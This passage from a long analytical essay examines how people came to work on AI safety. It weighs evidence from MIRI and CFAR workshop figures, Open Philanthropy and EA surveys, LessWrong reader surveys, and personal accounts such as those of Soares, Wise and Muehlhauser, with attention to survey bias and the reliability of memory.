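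MIRI was also too optimistic about hiring. In May 2019 it wrote that one person from the 2018 AIRCS workshops had joined full time, four had become interns and about ten had good prospects of joining within a year. Seven months later it had hired only six graduates of the 2018 and 2019 workshops, including the one who had joined by May.

Success stories also leave out people like Arthur, a programmer who hoped for an internship at MIRI. In *AIRCS Workshop*, he described how awkward it was to attend a workshop that was also a job interview. In one exercise, he felt he was supposed to be as honest as possible about his feelings while MIRI was deciding whether to take him. MIRI turned him down half a week later. Buck Shlegeris, MIRI's recruiter, replied that Arthur was a smart, good programmer but didn't know enough about AI safety to be a good fit right away. Shlegeris had suspected this beforehand,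 and the workshop confirmed it. AIRCS therefore admitted newcomers, but they were at a disadvantage when MIRI chose whom to hire. Arthur said he still appreciated the workshop.

CFAR was quite open about these weaknesses. It asked the alumni it interviewed what they would be doing if they had never come across CFAR. It hoped that pride, which would lead people to say they would be doing valuable work anyway, would offset the politeness of giving CFAR the credit. It also asked about other influences, and left out five people whose paths CFAR didn't seem to have affected much. It acknowledged that its method would tend to miss people CFAR had drawn away from more valuable work. In the 2019 appeal, it told donors who thought little of MIRI's research to lower their estimate of CFAR accordingly, and admitted that neither it nor its participants could predict well what would have happened otherwise.

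CFAR also tried using a control group. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* describes how its writer volunteered for a study of whether CFAR worked, was assigned to the control group, and never attended a workshop. Such a study could show whether workshops changed people's habits or how they felt about their lives, but would have had little chance of detecting an effect on careers. If a workshop doubled a person's chance of joining MIRI from 1% to 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. CFAR had only 894 alumni after five years.

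A more practical improvement would have been to report separately how many graduates worked in the field and how many did so because of the program. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* does this for a later course outside the rationalist community. After the course, 123 graduates (37% of the cohort) were working about full time on AI safety. Eighteen participants had already been doing so when the course began, and BlueDot estimated that only 20 (about 6%) would not be in the field without it. This estimate still relies partly on what graduates said about themselves.

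The summer fellows program could have provided a better test. In 2018 it had at least 140 more applications than places, and MIRI described the applicants as extremely strong. Many rejected applicants must have been almost as good as the people accepted, and just as interested in AI safety. Following the best of them for a few years would have shown how many entered the field without the program.

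## What do surveys show about the weight of each channel?

CFAR and MIRI could count only the people who came to their own programs, so their figures can't show how a workshop compared with a blog or a friend. In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed a wider group about all of these. Claire Zabel, who led its grants for building the EA community, designed the survey with her colleague Eli Rose to learn which projects had drawn people in and helped them do more good. Rose wrote up the results.

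### Whom Open Philanthropy invited

The survey was for people doing or considering what Open Philanthropy called "longtermist priority work", meaning work it considered especially valuable for the long-term future. Many worked on AI risk or planned to, but others had chosen biosecurity or building the EA and related communities. Advisers in each field recommended people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good. As a rough standard, an adviser had to be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization to keep the person from being barred from the field forever.

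Open Philanthropy sent 242 invitations, offered $200 per completed survey and got 217 replies, almost 90%. With so few people not responding, the choice of whom to invite is a larger possible source of bias. Some advisers worked at organizations that the survey asked about. Zabel and Rose also wanted people who knew enough about EA or related ideas that the questions wouldn't seem strange. In Open Philanthropy's comparison, its respondents were much more involved in EA than people who took the general EA Survey. A machine learning researcher who took up safety after reading an academic paper, and had never met an effective altruist, would probably not have received an invitation.

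The survey can't show what share of AI safety researchers came through rationalist channels. It can compare the channels only among people who already had some connection to EA or the rationalist community, and it mixes AI safety with other fields.

The survey's timing also favors some channels over others. Zabel and Rose looked for people whose careers they or their advisers had come to rate much more highly since mid-2017, hoping to capture recent influences. But people typically came to an adviser's attention two to four years after first hearing of these ideas. Rose estimated in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most of the influences in the survey dated from 2015 to 2018. CFAR held workshops throughout those years, but the visiting fellowships and most of HPMOR came earlier. An older channel could therefore have scored low simply because the survey came too late to capture its influence.

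### First contact at about twenty

Respondents described in their own words how they had first learned about "EA/EA-adjacent ideas". Open Philanthropy used this phrase for effective altruism, concern for the long-term future, work on global catastrophic risks and the parts of rationalist thought that deal with improving the world. The median respondent was 20 at the time, and 27% were 18 or younger. The median year was 2015, but the years are approximate because Rose calculated them from people's ages.

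This is broader than first contact with AI risk. Someone who at 19 read the philosopher Peter Singer on helping the poor, and at 23 first heard about dangerous AI, would appear in these figures as a 19-year-old.

A friend, partner, relative or other personal contact played some part in 79 of the 217 cases (36%). Rose's stricter category, which counted only cases where that person was central to the experience, covered about 26% of respondents and was still the most common answer. No individual's name came up more than twice, so a few active recruiters can't account for the result.

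HPMOR's count in the stricter category depended a good deal on how Rose treated recommendations from friends. If a friend mentioned the story in passing, and the respondent loved it and went on to spend a lot of time on LessWrong, Rose credited HPMOR and not the friend. Mara, the invented student whose roommate sent her the story, would therefore count under HPMOR, although she would also be one of the 79. Rose's intuition was that anyone could have recommended the story, but no other book could have replaced it. Rose conceded in Open Philanthropy's report that the distinction might be "ill-advised and inconsistent", and a different rule would credit some of HPMOR's recruits to their friends.

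LessWrong and HPMOR each introduced a somewhat larger share of these respondents than of those in *EA Survey 2020*, a much bigger survey by the research group Rethink Priorities. LessWrong's share in that survey was at most about 9%, even with HPMOR's readers included, because it was not among the top three answers and the third had about 9% of responses. Among 217 people, 9% is about 20, and the usual margin of error is roughly four percentage points either way, so a modest difference between the two surveys could easily be chance.

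Recording only one first contact per person can also miss a second. Thirteen respondents said they had discovered two parts of the community independently, such as LessWrong and GiveWell, and only later learned that they were connected. They mentioned this without being asked, so Rose thought the true number was probably much higher.

### How impact points work

The rest of the survey focused more on what had helped people do good, at any stage, than on how they arrived. Respondents rated 34 influences: organizations, written works, and places for discussion such as forums and local groups. An influence earned 1 point if it had "slightly helped" someone, 3 if it had "helped", and 10 if it had "helped a lot". Equivalent levels of hindrance subtracted the same number of points, and a neutral effect scored 0. Respondents could choose each of the two strongest options at most three times.

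If someone ticked several options for one influence, Rose averaged the points. A person who said LessWrong had both helped (3) and slightly hindered (−1) them would give it (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 point. Rose then added up each influence's points and divided by the total for all influences to get its share.

A second version weighted each respondent by how much good advisers guessed the person's career would do, so one person with a weight of 100 counted as much as two with weights of 50. An influence's total is the sum of *w* × *s* over all respondents, where *w* is a respondent's weight and *s* is the respondent's average score for that influence. In the unweighted version, every *w* is 1.

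Three invented respondents show how much the weights can matter:

| Respondent | Weight | Score for a blog | Score for a workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | Helped a lot: 10 | Slightly helped: 1 |
| Ben | 20 | Helped and slightly hindered: 1 | Helped a lot: 10 |
| Chloe | 20 | Hindered: −3 | Helped: 3 |
| Unweighted total | | 8 | 14 |
| Weighted total | | 960 | 360 |

The workshop gets 64% of the points without weights, but the blog gets 73% with them, entirely because the advisers think so highly of Ana. The blog's weighted share would drop to 57% if the three levels of help were worth 1, 2 and 3 points instead of 1, 3 and 10, and hindrance changed to match. Rose acknowledged that people might disagree with the point values.

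In the real survey, most weights were below 100 and a few were far higher. Rose called the weights guesses. People who had worked in their fields longer tended to get higher ones. The main results did not change much when Rose left out the lowest-weighted 30% or so. OpenAI was an exception and did much better with weights than without. Its employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased the good they could do.

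OpenAI's score also shows why impact points don't measure how people entered the field. A researcher hired by OpenAI after years in the field could give it 10 points, as many as a student might give the blog post that first got them worried about AI. The total combines first contact, persuasion, recruitment and later help on the job.

### How the rationalist channels ranked

The highest-scoring project received about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none received more than 10% of the total. Zabel and Rose had thought it plausible that a few projects would be more than a hundred times as influential as the others. Organizations together received 60% to 70% of the credit, written works 20% to 30%, and places for discussion, including local groups, 10% to 20%.

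Rose sorted the strongest performers into two tiers. The top tier, for influences that scored well on many different measures, consisted of Yudkowsky's writings, the works of Singer and Nick Bostrom, the Future of Humanity Institute, local and university EA groups, the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, and the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Centre got most of its points from conferences such as the one where Hubinger met people from MIRI. The second tier, for influences that did very well on some measures and much less well on others, included CFAR, LessWrong and OpenAI. MIRI was on the list of 34 but made neither tier.

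LessWrong ranked below Yudkowsky, but that depended on how the survey divided credit between them. Zabel and Rose told respondents to credit the Sequences and his other writing to him, not to the site where many had read them. Soares, for example, would have had to credit Yudkowsky for persuading him, and LessWrong only for things like letting MIRI see his progress. HPMOR presumably counted as Yudkowsky's writing too, so we can't tell from his place in the top tier how much of his influence came from the story and how much from the essays.

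CFAR's ranking involved a similar choice. When respondents named AIRCS or the summer fellows program among their most important influences, Rose split the credit equally between CFAR and MIRI, as Salamon had recommended. The split was reasonable, but someone who thought MIRI's research was the main attraction could have given MIRI more credit and ranked CFAR lower.

A handful of different answers could also have moved some entries several places in these rankings. When respondents chose the most important factors in their lives, CFAR came fourth in the unweighted ranking of organizations, works, people and discussion places, although fewer than 16 of the 217 named it.

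Conversations got more credit than written works in the only comparison that included them. Rose counted direct dealings with particular people as a separate category, which got about 30% of the credit, compared with 40% for organizations, 15% for written works and 10% for groups. This supports what Grace and Krakovna said about the people who changed their minds. But the 30% also includes mentors and colleagues who helped people already in the field, so it is not an estimate of how many people entered the field through conversation.

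### Asking with and without a list

Rose used four measures of which influences mattered most. Two came from open questions at the start of the survey, before respondents had seen the list of 34, and two from questions about the list.

| Measure | Did respondents have a list? | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Top factors | No | Up to four of the most important things in the respondent's life |
| Mentions | No | Anything the respondent brought up, however minor |
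| Impact points | Yes | Every rating, from harmful to very helpful |
| Top influences | Yes | Up to three of the most helpful influences |

The weighted rankings depended on whether people had the list when they answered. Local EA groups came first or tied for first without it, but fourth or seventh with it. Open Philanthropy moved from 13th or 15th without the list to first or second with it. Rose advised readers mostly to ignore that high ranking, because Open Philanthropy was running the survey, could see who had given each answer, and had funded many of the other influences.

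Some respondents also contradicted themselves. Rose examined 50 of them and found that about 20% named an organization, work or discussion place among the most important factors in their lives, then chose a different one instead when asked to pick from the list. If the second influence had mattered more, they should have named it the first time.

One possible explanation is that people answer an easier question when they are given a list. When asked whether CFAR helped them, they may instead answer whether they like CFAR. But a list can also remind people of something they had forgotten. Soares described HPMOR's part in his story six months before his January 2014 account, which left it out. A list that included HPMOR might well have reminded him of it.

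Open questions also had a drawback, because respondents could name anything in their lives, so even the most successful channels got only a small share of the answers. When asked for their top factors, respondents gave 867 answers, and about 62% of these were neither specific people nor any of the organizations, works or discussion places that Rose was tracking. Some respondents named a supportive family or an altruistic temperament.

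Rose saw no good way to decide between the four measures and recommended giving them about equal weight, which makes sense for a funder comparing projects. For studying entry routes, the open questions are better evidence that a channel was a major part of someone's story, while the list is better for finding minor links that people leave out. In Open Philanthropy's last set of results, Rose warned that people may remember their younger selves as already holding beliefs they acquired later. Someone who misremembers this way could give a blog too little credit for persuading them and too much for reaching a reader who already agreed.

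### Why rationalist sources were more controversial

Respondents also said how they felt about each influence. Rose excluded the neutral answers, since some probably meant no opinion, and calculated what share of the rest were positive. Ten of the 34 influences were rationalist or close to it, and on average they scored lower than the others. Respondents were also more likely to say that these ten had reduced the good they could do.

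Even so, some rationalist organizations and writings scored very well, and one that scored poorly had so few ratings that its low score could be due to chance. The lowest score, 17%, went to something outside the rationalist group.

This measure is the share of positive ratings among all positive and negative ones, not how much a source helped people, so a controversial source can score lower and still do a lot of good. If 50 people feel positively about a blog and 15 feel negatively, it scores 77%. A blog with five admirers and no critics scores 100%, although it has probably influenced far fewer people. Yudkowsky's writings could therefore be in the top tier even if unusually many respondents disliked them. Open Philanthropy found that negative ratings accounted for less than 10% of the impact points for all but a few influences, so they made little difference to most totals.

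This pattern is hard to check elsewhere. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* covered both positive and negative influences, but was not designed for comparing the answers directly. Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023 and got about 350 responses. One of its grantmakers considered the two surveys good evidence that LessWrong had affected many careers in AI safety, but doubted that such surveys could measure harm well.

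### LessWrong in the surveys of effective altruists

The EA Survey reaches many more people than Open Philanthropy's survey did, including donors and people with no interest in AI. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* allowed respondents only one answer about how they first heard of effective altruism, but as many as they liked about what got them involved.

Among respondents who supported work on AI and other long-term causes, 26% had first heard of EA through LessWrong, compared with 12% of all respondents. Supporters were therefore about 2.2 times as likely as the average respondent to have come through LessWrong, and people who came through LessWrong were about 2.2 times as likely as the average respondent to support these causes. The gap between supporters and other respondents was larger, because the 12% includes supporters. If supporters made up a fifth of the sample, for example,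 only 8.5% of the others would have come through LessWrong, about a third of the supporters' rate.

This is good evidence of a connection between LessWrong and concern about AI, but the site might still have produced few researchers. An accountant who thinks AI is the most important problem and does nothing about it counts as a supporter, the same as someone who studies it full time. Also, 74% of supporters had first heard of EA somewhere other than LessWrong.

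The survey question was also about effective altruism (EA) rather than AI. Someone could have read the Sequences and worried about AI for years before learning of EA from a LessWrong post. Others heard of EA first and came to AI later. About 60% of the longtermists in these surveys had once prioritized a different cause. The connection doesn't prove that LessWrong persuaded anyone, because people who already found arguments about AI interesting had more reason to read the site.

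LessWrong's share of first introductions fell from 39% in 2014, when it was the most common answer, to below 10% ten years later. In the *EA Survey 2017 Series*, it was one of the two leading sources for all respondents but was already outside the top five for people who had joined that year. By 2020, when 1,912 people answered the question, personal contacts led with 16.3%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 12.8%. *EA Survey 2022*, by Sleegers and Moss, again found LessWrong in decline, while personal contacts had risen to 22.6%.

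The fall from 39% probably exaggerates how much LessWrong's influence shrank. The organizers of the first survey publicized it on LessWrong and in Facebook groups, which would have brought in a disproportionate number of LessWrong users. The 2020 survey shows how large such an effect could be. A quarter of its respondents had followed a link from 80,000 Hours, and when Rethink Priorities excluded them, the share who had first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours fell from 12.8% to about 8%. Rethink Priorities considered this an overcorrection, since people who discover EA through an organization are also more likely to hear about a survey from it. If recruitment through LessWrong had a similar effect in 2014, LessWrong's true share that year was somewhat below 39%, by an unknown amount.

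The shares also have to add up to 100%, so as more people found EA through 80,000 Hours, podcasts and university groups, LessWrong's share would have fallen even if as many people as before had found EA through it. The drop is therefore poor evidence that fewer people were entering AI safety through the site.

Since 2017, about 20% of respondents have said LessWrong was important for getting them involved in EA, more than twice the share who say they first heard of EA there. Other channels show similar gaps. In 2020, about half of respondents called 80,000 Hours important, roughly four times as many as had first heard of EA from it. *A taxonomy of EA origin stories* describes an early survey in which 126 people had first heard of EA from friends and 237 said personal contact had been important. Much of the gap comes from letting people choose several answers, so it doesn't necessarily mean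 that LessWrong was better at persuading people than at finding them.

The reported importance of each channel also varied by gender. Women and nonbinary people were less likely than men to call LessWrong important in 2020. In 2022, about 30% of women and nonbinary people had first heard of EA from someone they knew, compared with 18% of men. A survey with more women would have made personal contact look more important and LessWrong less so, even if both channels had worked the same way.

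HPMOR is hard to find in these figures because it had no category of its own. Sleegers and Moss found that, among books that introduced people to EA, it ranked next after Singer's books and *Doing Good Better*, William MacAskill's introduction to effective altruism. But in other years, some people who had come through HPMOR chose LessWrong as their answer, so a count of books misses them.

### LessWrong's surveys of its own readers

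LessWrong users have surveyed one another since 2009. Their surveys can describe the site's readers, but finding the site is only a first contact with the community, and many readers have never considered working on AI.

Turnout varied so much that these surveys are hard to compare over time. *2022 Survey Results* lists 166 respondents in 2009, 1,636 in 2013 and 3,083 in 2016, but only 61 in 2020 and 186 in 2022. The highest figure came during the site's decline, so turnout was not a reliable sign of readership.

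In the 2022 LessWrong survey, 72% of those who answered the question about past participation had never taken one before, so the results are weak evidence about the readers of 2009 or 2010. Almost half of respondents had also taken that year's survey of readers of Scott Alexander's blog. Because the respondents to these surveys overlap, similar results from two of them are weaker confirmation than they appear.

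### People the surveys miss

Rose described Open Philanthropy's survey as mostly "data about success stories". Someone who read HPMOR, disliked it and then avoided the subject would never have received an invitation. If a workshop brought in ten researchers and put off thirty who might have come by another route, the survey could record the ten and miss the thirty. The negative reactions to rationalist sources came from people who stayed involved anyway, and nobody knows how many others reacted the same way and stayed away.

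The EA Survey is open to more people, but those who have left the movement have little reason to take it. This affects comparisons between channels if people who came through some channels are more likely to leave. In a comment on the forum version of *EA Survey 2020*, a member of the survey team compared the 2019 and 2020 editions and saw signs of more dropout among people who came through podcasts than among those who came through personal contacts. A channel that brought in many people who stayed only briefly will look smaller in each later survey, even though the number of people it introduced hasn't changed.

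For the early rationalist channels, the most serious gap in the surveys is their poor coverage of people who entered before 2014. The visiting fellowships and first meetups had recruited almost all of their people by then. The EA Survey began in 2014, so it reached earlier arrivals only if they were still around to answer. Open Philanthropy's survey included people who had first heard of these ideas before 2014, but generally only if its staff or advisers had come to think much more highly of their careers since mid-2017. It was therefore likely to miss the best-known early recruits, such as Christiano, whom Open Philanthropy was already consulting in 2015. It also tended to leave out early arrivals who had not yet done anything impressive.

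## What reasons do these people give for joining?

Surveys can show that Yudkowsky's essays influenced many careers, but not why some readers changed jobs and others lost interest. The best evidence for that is what people have written about their own motives. Nate Soares gave one of the fullest accounts in early 2014, while he was still a software engineer at Google. In *On saving the world*, he wrote that he had wanted to save the world for almost ten years before he learned that AI might endanger it.

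### Soares already had a cause

Soares grew up Catholic in a village of about 1,200 people. On his eighth birthday he asked his priest how he could reaffirm his faith and do something for God. As far as he remembers, he gave away some of his allowance and made a public confession. The adults made a fuss over him, which puzzled him. He wondered why they weren't out helping the sick if they believed what they said in church. He concluded that many people hold beliefs they aren't willing to act on, and he kept that distrust after his faith faded.

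At 14 he learned how the US government works. He had assumed that very smart people had designed it with great care, but he found it clumsy and full of loopholes. He could think of a dozen improvements but realized that a ninth grader's improvements would probably backfire, so he first proposed a way to test many changes at once and keep the ones that worked. He decided to save the world, though he expected to fail. He reasoned that if everyone gave up because the odds were so poor, the one person in a million who could succeed would never try.

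For most of the next decade he tried to design a better social system. Several times he thought a design was perfect and then found a fatal flaw in it. He also had trouble getting anyone to listen, because people got stuck on the early steps of his argument and never reached the part he cared about. By the time he worked at Google, he was spending his evenings on a book about modest political reforms and a website meant to teach clearer thinking.

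His research for the website led him back to the Sequences. He recognized the slow, winding explanations of someone who had the same trouble being understood. He also saw readers arguing about points two or three steps before the interesting ones, just as his own listeners had. He wrote that this familiar pattern, "above all else", made him pay attention.

He accepted the danger of AI easily because he already believed most of the argument's premises. He thought society handled large problems badly and that very little could hold back a strong intelligence. He had vaguely supposed that an AI would find good values for itself, but he soon gave that up because he was a moral relativist. He was more shaken to realize that in almost ten years he had never asked whether redesigning governments was the best way to help.

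Soares then tried not to repeat his mistake. He had learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky, so he knew he was biased toward Yudkowsky's view, and he didn't want to seize on a second big problem just because it was bigger than the first. He went back to the beginning and watched for particular errors, such as trusting a story because its details fit together, or accepting an argument only because the stakes were enormous. This took many months, and by July 2013 he agreed with MIRI.

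He didn't say which objections he had taken most seriously, and he ended up agreeing with the people who had first alarmed him. He would have agreed with them if they were right, but he could also have agreed because he failed to correct his bias.

Soares was ambitious long before he found a new cause in the Sequences. He said his passion "was not recently kindled, it was merely redirected".

### Why Julia Wise resisted

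Julia Wise, later a community organizer in effective altruism (EA), read a lot of LessWrong in the summer of 2011 and disliked the idea of spending money on AI risk. In *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization* (2022), she recalled that she was already devoted to global health and didn't want another cause competing with it. Donating to MIRI seemed to be the only practical thing to do about AI, and she didn't understand how MIRI's work would help. The people involved also all seemed to be "California tech guys", a culture she didn't share.

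She understood the argument that an AI with the wrong goals might be the end of everything, but she thought this might not be so bad, given how much suffering there was in the world. She also didn't know what anyone could do about it, so she left the subject alone for about six years.

In 2017 a friend and coworker of Wise's, who had once worked at an early version of MIRI, talked to some old friends and became very worried that advanced AI might arrive soon. The friend was a former civil rights lawyer from Detroit and a member of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Wise felt that she was one of "My People", and her alarm made Wise take the danger seriously.

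Wise had some good reasons to be influenced by her friend. The friend shared her values and knew people who had thought about AI for years, so the friend's worry counted as some evidence. The friend's being from Detroit and not California was irrelevant, and Wise herself wrote that a person's subculture reveals little about whether the person is right. LessWrong users had also been enthusiastic about cryonics, or freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, which she thought deserved far less attention than AI safety.

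Her other objections had also weakened. When she looked at the field again, she found projects in AI policy that were easier to understand. She had become a mother and strongly wanted her children to have long, healthy lives. She noticed that her concern about lives containing more suffering than happiness was much stronger when her depression was worse.

Wise grew more willing to donate to AI safety, but she saw little obvious work that still needed money, so she kept giving to global health and to building the EA community. She also began encouraging other people to consider working on global catastrophic risks, though she didn't become an AI safety researcher herself. A count of people who first read about AI risk on LessWrong would include her, even though the site had mostly put her off.

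Soares and Wise read the same site within about two years of each other, and neither found the basic argument hard to accept. But Soares felt the writer was like him, while Wise felt different from the whole group. This difference probably mattered at least as much as the argument did.

### Four kinds of reason

People mostly give four kinds of reasons for joining: they found the argument convincing, wanted to do a great deal of good, were drawn to the technical problems, or liked the company of like-minded people. All but the last appear in *How to become an AI safety researcher*, which summarizes the paths of eleven people, based on conversations with an interviewer working on a project at the organization Nonlinear. The interviewer mainly wanted to know what skills and training the work required, so motives come up only in passing. The summary for William Saunders, who read early rationalist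 and EA material in college and later joined OpenAI's alignment team, doesn't include his reasons for choosing the field.

All eleven knew at least something about EA or the rationalist community, and most were active in one or both. The interviewer warned that they were not a random sample and that the method missed people who had tried and failed to enter the field. One of the eleven, Vael Gates, asked not to be thought of as an AI safety researcher.

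Several of the eleven credited an argument they had read. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* convinced Alex Turner that AI safety was a big problem, and it led Stephen Casper to switch from biology to statistics and machine learning. An article on the blog Wait But Why convinced Ondrej Bajgar that AI would be hugely important, so he studied machine learning, at first with no particular interest in safety. He went to work for IBM and gradually became worried after attending large AI conferences, where the field seemed to be moving fast with little attention to long-term effects.

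Luke Muehlhauser credited the argument itself more than almost anyone else did. He wrote *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser, 2013) to explain why he took the idea seriously. He thinks he found LessWrong in mid-2010, and there he read a 1965 paragraph by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good argued that a machine much smarter than any person could design even better machines, which would leave human intelligence far behind. In the chapter *My Own Story*, Muehlhauser wrote that the paragraph "ran me over like a train", because it followed from things he already believed. He looked for counterarguments for a week, accepted the conclusion and spent the next month reading almost everything Yudkowsky had written.

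When Muehlhauser told this story on LessWrong, one reader asked what he could have believed beforehand that would let a single paragraph change his life. Another replied that the paragraph had only drawn his attention to an inconsistency in his thinking, without giving him new evidence. This is a fair defense, but the second reader also pointed out that Muehlhauser hadn't explained which of his beliefs implied the conclusion. Without that explanation, nobody else could check the most important step.

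Muehlhauser also considered a less flattering explanation. He had been an evangelical Christian before he lost his faith and started a popular atheist blog. He imagined a critic saying that losing his religion had left him needing an epic purpose, which he found in saving the world from AI. He replied, correctly, that this didn't address the evidence about AI, but he admitted that parts of it were "certainly true". He didn't remember feeling that he was on a cosmic mission as a Christian, though his theology had committed him to one. He did know that he was drawn to epic things, such as the rock band Muse and the film *Avatar*. That taste could help explain why he quit his job when other people who read the same paragraph did not.

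Others wanted to do good before they became interested in AI and, like Soares, had yet to find a problem to work on. Dan Hendrycks read the philosopher Shelly Kagan's *The Limits of Morality* in high school, which motivated him to work exceptionally hard. In his first year of college someone suggested AI to him, and he chose it over a career in trading. Scott Emmons became interested in utilitarianism after reading Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics* for a college course, and then found AI safety through *Superintelligence* and the career advice of 80,000 Hours. Ethan Perez was good at math and was looking for a useful way to apply it.

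Neel Nanda found the arguments about AI convincing as a teenager but did nothing about them for years. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he couldn't imagine wanting a career in which he wasn't "at the forefront of this helping it go better". Someone can care about both being at the forefront and making AI go better, and Nanda didn't try to separate the two. He was also explaining his success, not why he had joined, and he attributed most of it to luck. He had entered a tiny research field just before it grew quickly, and he found that he really enjoyed supervising people.

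Some people became interested in the technical problems before they were thinking about safety. John Wentworth spent five years as a data scientist and became deeply interested in what it means for something to be an agent, though not at first in connection with AI. In 2018 he quit his job at a startup, and that year a series of posts came out about agents that are part of the world they reason about. The posts were strikingly similar to some of his own work. He attended MIRI's summer fellows program and got a grant to work on AI safety. He had known about AI safety since college, but the posts showed him that people in the field cared about questions he was already working on.

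Soares was also attracted to the technical work, although his main reason was moral. To help MIRI, he wrote, he needed only to get good at logic and decision theory by reading textbooks. He could measure his progress, and he found the work "joyfully easy" compared with persuading the whole world to accept strange political ideas. He had been terrified that all he could do was earn money and donate it. He must have found it easier to commit to a cause that needed the skills he most enjoyed using, even if he would have donated anyway.

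None of the eleven interview summaries lists the company of like-minded people as a reason for joining, although several describe its effects. Ramana Kumar made many connections at a MIRI workshop, which led to joint research with Benja Fallenstein. Kumar later joined DeepMind's safety team. Sonia Joseph said that HPMOR appealed to "smart outsiders". Soares wrote that he had been unable for nine years to find people who took his plans seriously, and that MIRI had already spent years finding people who could work on the problem. Under his post, one reader remarked that LessWrong users seemed unable or unwilling to keep important ideas separate from the rest of their lives. Another replied that this was one of the traits "that makes me feel at home here".

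Soares still thought friends were important when Raskin spoke to him around the time his 2025 book came out. In *Interview with Nate Soares*, he said that belonging to the rationalist community was "mostly a question of who your friends are". Raskin complained that rationalists' arguments were often clever but didn't seem to correspond to reality. Soares answered that many rationalists lacked the skill of not getting bullied into believing something. He distinguished being bullied into a belief from changing one's mind because an argument is compelling. The distinction is sound but hard for newcomers to apply, since they may want to be friends with the people making the argument.

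A 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, summarized in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), describes the same risk from outside the field. The researchers observed the field's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. They saw a danger that people would all come to think alike. People inside the field worry about this too. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), McLean asked 17 AI safety experts what mistakes their movement had made, and common answers included being too insular and not thinking independently enough.

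Most of these people had more than one reason for joining, and the reasons affected them in different ways. A wish to do good made Soares willing to give up his plan, the argument led him to AI, and he then found work he enjoyed among people who understood him. Jacob Steinhardt, if the Stanford comment is his, cared about safety but chose AI mainly because it would change so much. Asking for a single main reason would hide these differences, as asking for a single channel does.

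### What AE Studio measured

In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. It found nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). The company asked respondents about their backgrounds, personalities, moral values and opinions on alignment, and had them guess what other researchers thought. It didn't ask why they had joined the field, so the survey offers at most indirect evidence of their motives.

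The researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism (a tendency toward negative emotions such as worry), openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. Berg and colleagues suggested that sensitivity to negative emotion might be part of what attracts people to AI safety. This is plausible, though regularly thinking about human extinction could also make people anxious. Personality scores tend to be fairly stable over a lifetime, which favors Berg and colleagues' explanation, but they had no scores from before people joined.

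The researchers also placed a high value on compassion, which the survey defined in terms of empathy, fairness and care for the vulnerable. AE Studio gave a similar survey to about 250 effective altruists who did no technical alignment work, and reported in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* that this group valued compassion significantly more than the researchers did. So sympathy for people in need may have played a smaller part in drawing researchers to alignment than in drawing others to effective altruism. But a person can want to prevent extinction for reasons this scale doesn't measure, such as concern for people who haven't been born yet.

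More than 70% of the alignment researchers showed extremely little preference for money now over more money later. Berg and colleagues thought this was consistent with caring about the long-term future. The result is only weak evidence of such concern, because waiting a few months for a larger payment is very different from caring about future generations, and people with comfortable salaries can afford to wait.

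The survey also supports Wise's impression of the people around AI safety. Men outnumbered women by about nine to one among the alignment researchers, compared with two to one among the effective altruists. But the survey is weak evidence about the early rationalist recruits, because only about 40% of the alignment researchers, or around 50 people, had been involved for two years or more. Most of the others must have joined after early 2022, long after the visiting fellowships and the first meetups.

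Respondents could also write about how a typical alignment researcher differs from other people. AE Studio had a language model summarize the answers, and reported that researchers saw themselves as highly intelligent, altruistic in a practical way and excellent at reasoning. The answers show which qualities the community admires, though not whether researchers have them. People telling this community why they joined therefore have a good reason to emphasize careful thought and leave out loneliness or ambition.

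### How far to trust these explanations

Accounts written soon after the events are easier to trust, and the delay varies a great deal:

| Account | Date | Time since the events |
|---|---|---|
| Soares's comment in the LessWrong welcome thread | July 2013 | Less than a year since he read the Sequences seriously |
| *On saving the world* | Early 2014 | About a year since he read the Sequences, ten since his decision at 14 |
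| Muehlhauser | 2013 | About three years since he found LessWrong |
| Wise | May 2022 | Eleven years since she first read about AI risk, five since her friend persuaded her |
| Raskin's interview with Soares | About 2025 | Twelve years since Soares came to agree with MIRI |

Soares's account of his persuasion is therefore much fresher than Wise's. But he wrote about his eighth birthday some 16 years later, and he admitted that the memory was fuzzy. Wise acknowledged that she hadn't spelled out her reasons to herself in 2011. Her list is what she later thought had been "going on under the surface", so she may have felt uncomfortable for reasons other than those she listed.

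The dates in these accounts can be slightly wrong. According to *How to become an AI safety researcher*, Kumar started reading LessWrong in 2008, when it was getting started, but the site didn't open until February 2009. Either the year is slightly off or he began with Overcoming Bias. The same interviews date Turner's reading of HPMOR to 2016 and of *Superintelligence* to 2017, but Turner told students at Grinnell that he changed his mind about AI in 2018. The 2017 date is more likely, because he studied a lot of mathematics and got to know researchers before starting an internship in 2018. If so, he read HPMOR only about a year before Bostrom's book persuaded him, which makes a connection between the two more plausible than it would seem from his talk alone.

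People also choose different details for different listeners. Turner recommended HPMOR to students who needed a reason to care about big problems, while the summary written for aspiring researchers gives more space to textbooks and contacts. In 2014 Soares said *The Phantom Tollbooth* and *Ishmael* had shaped him when he was young. When Raskin asked him about science fiction, he named *Ender's Game*, in which adults take a boy to a space station to save the planet. He may well have loved all three, but he remembered *Ender's Game* because of the question.

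A more serious difficulty is that a conversion story shows its author changing his mind, a skill that rationalists prize. In *My Own Story*, Muehlhauser says the Institute made him executive director partly because its staff could see he was willing to say "oops" and change his mind. Soares called his post a "rationalist coming-of-age story". LessWrong readers find a story in which a good argument overturns years of work more satisfying than one in which a bored engineer finds a more interesting job. This could have affected what both men wrote, even if they were honest.

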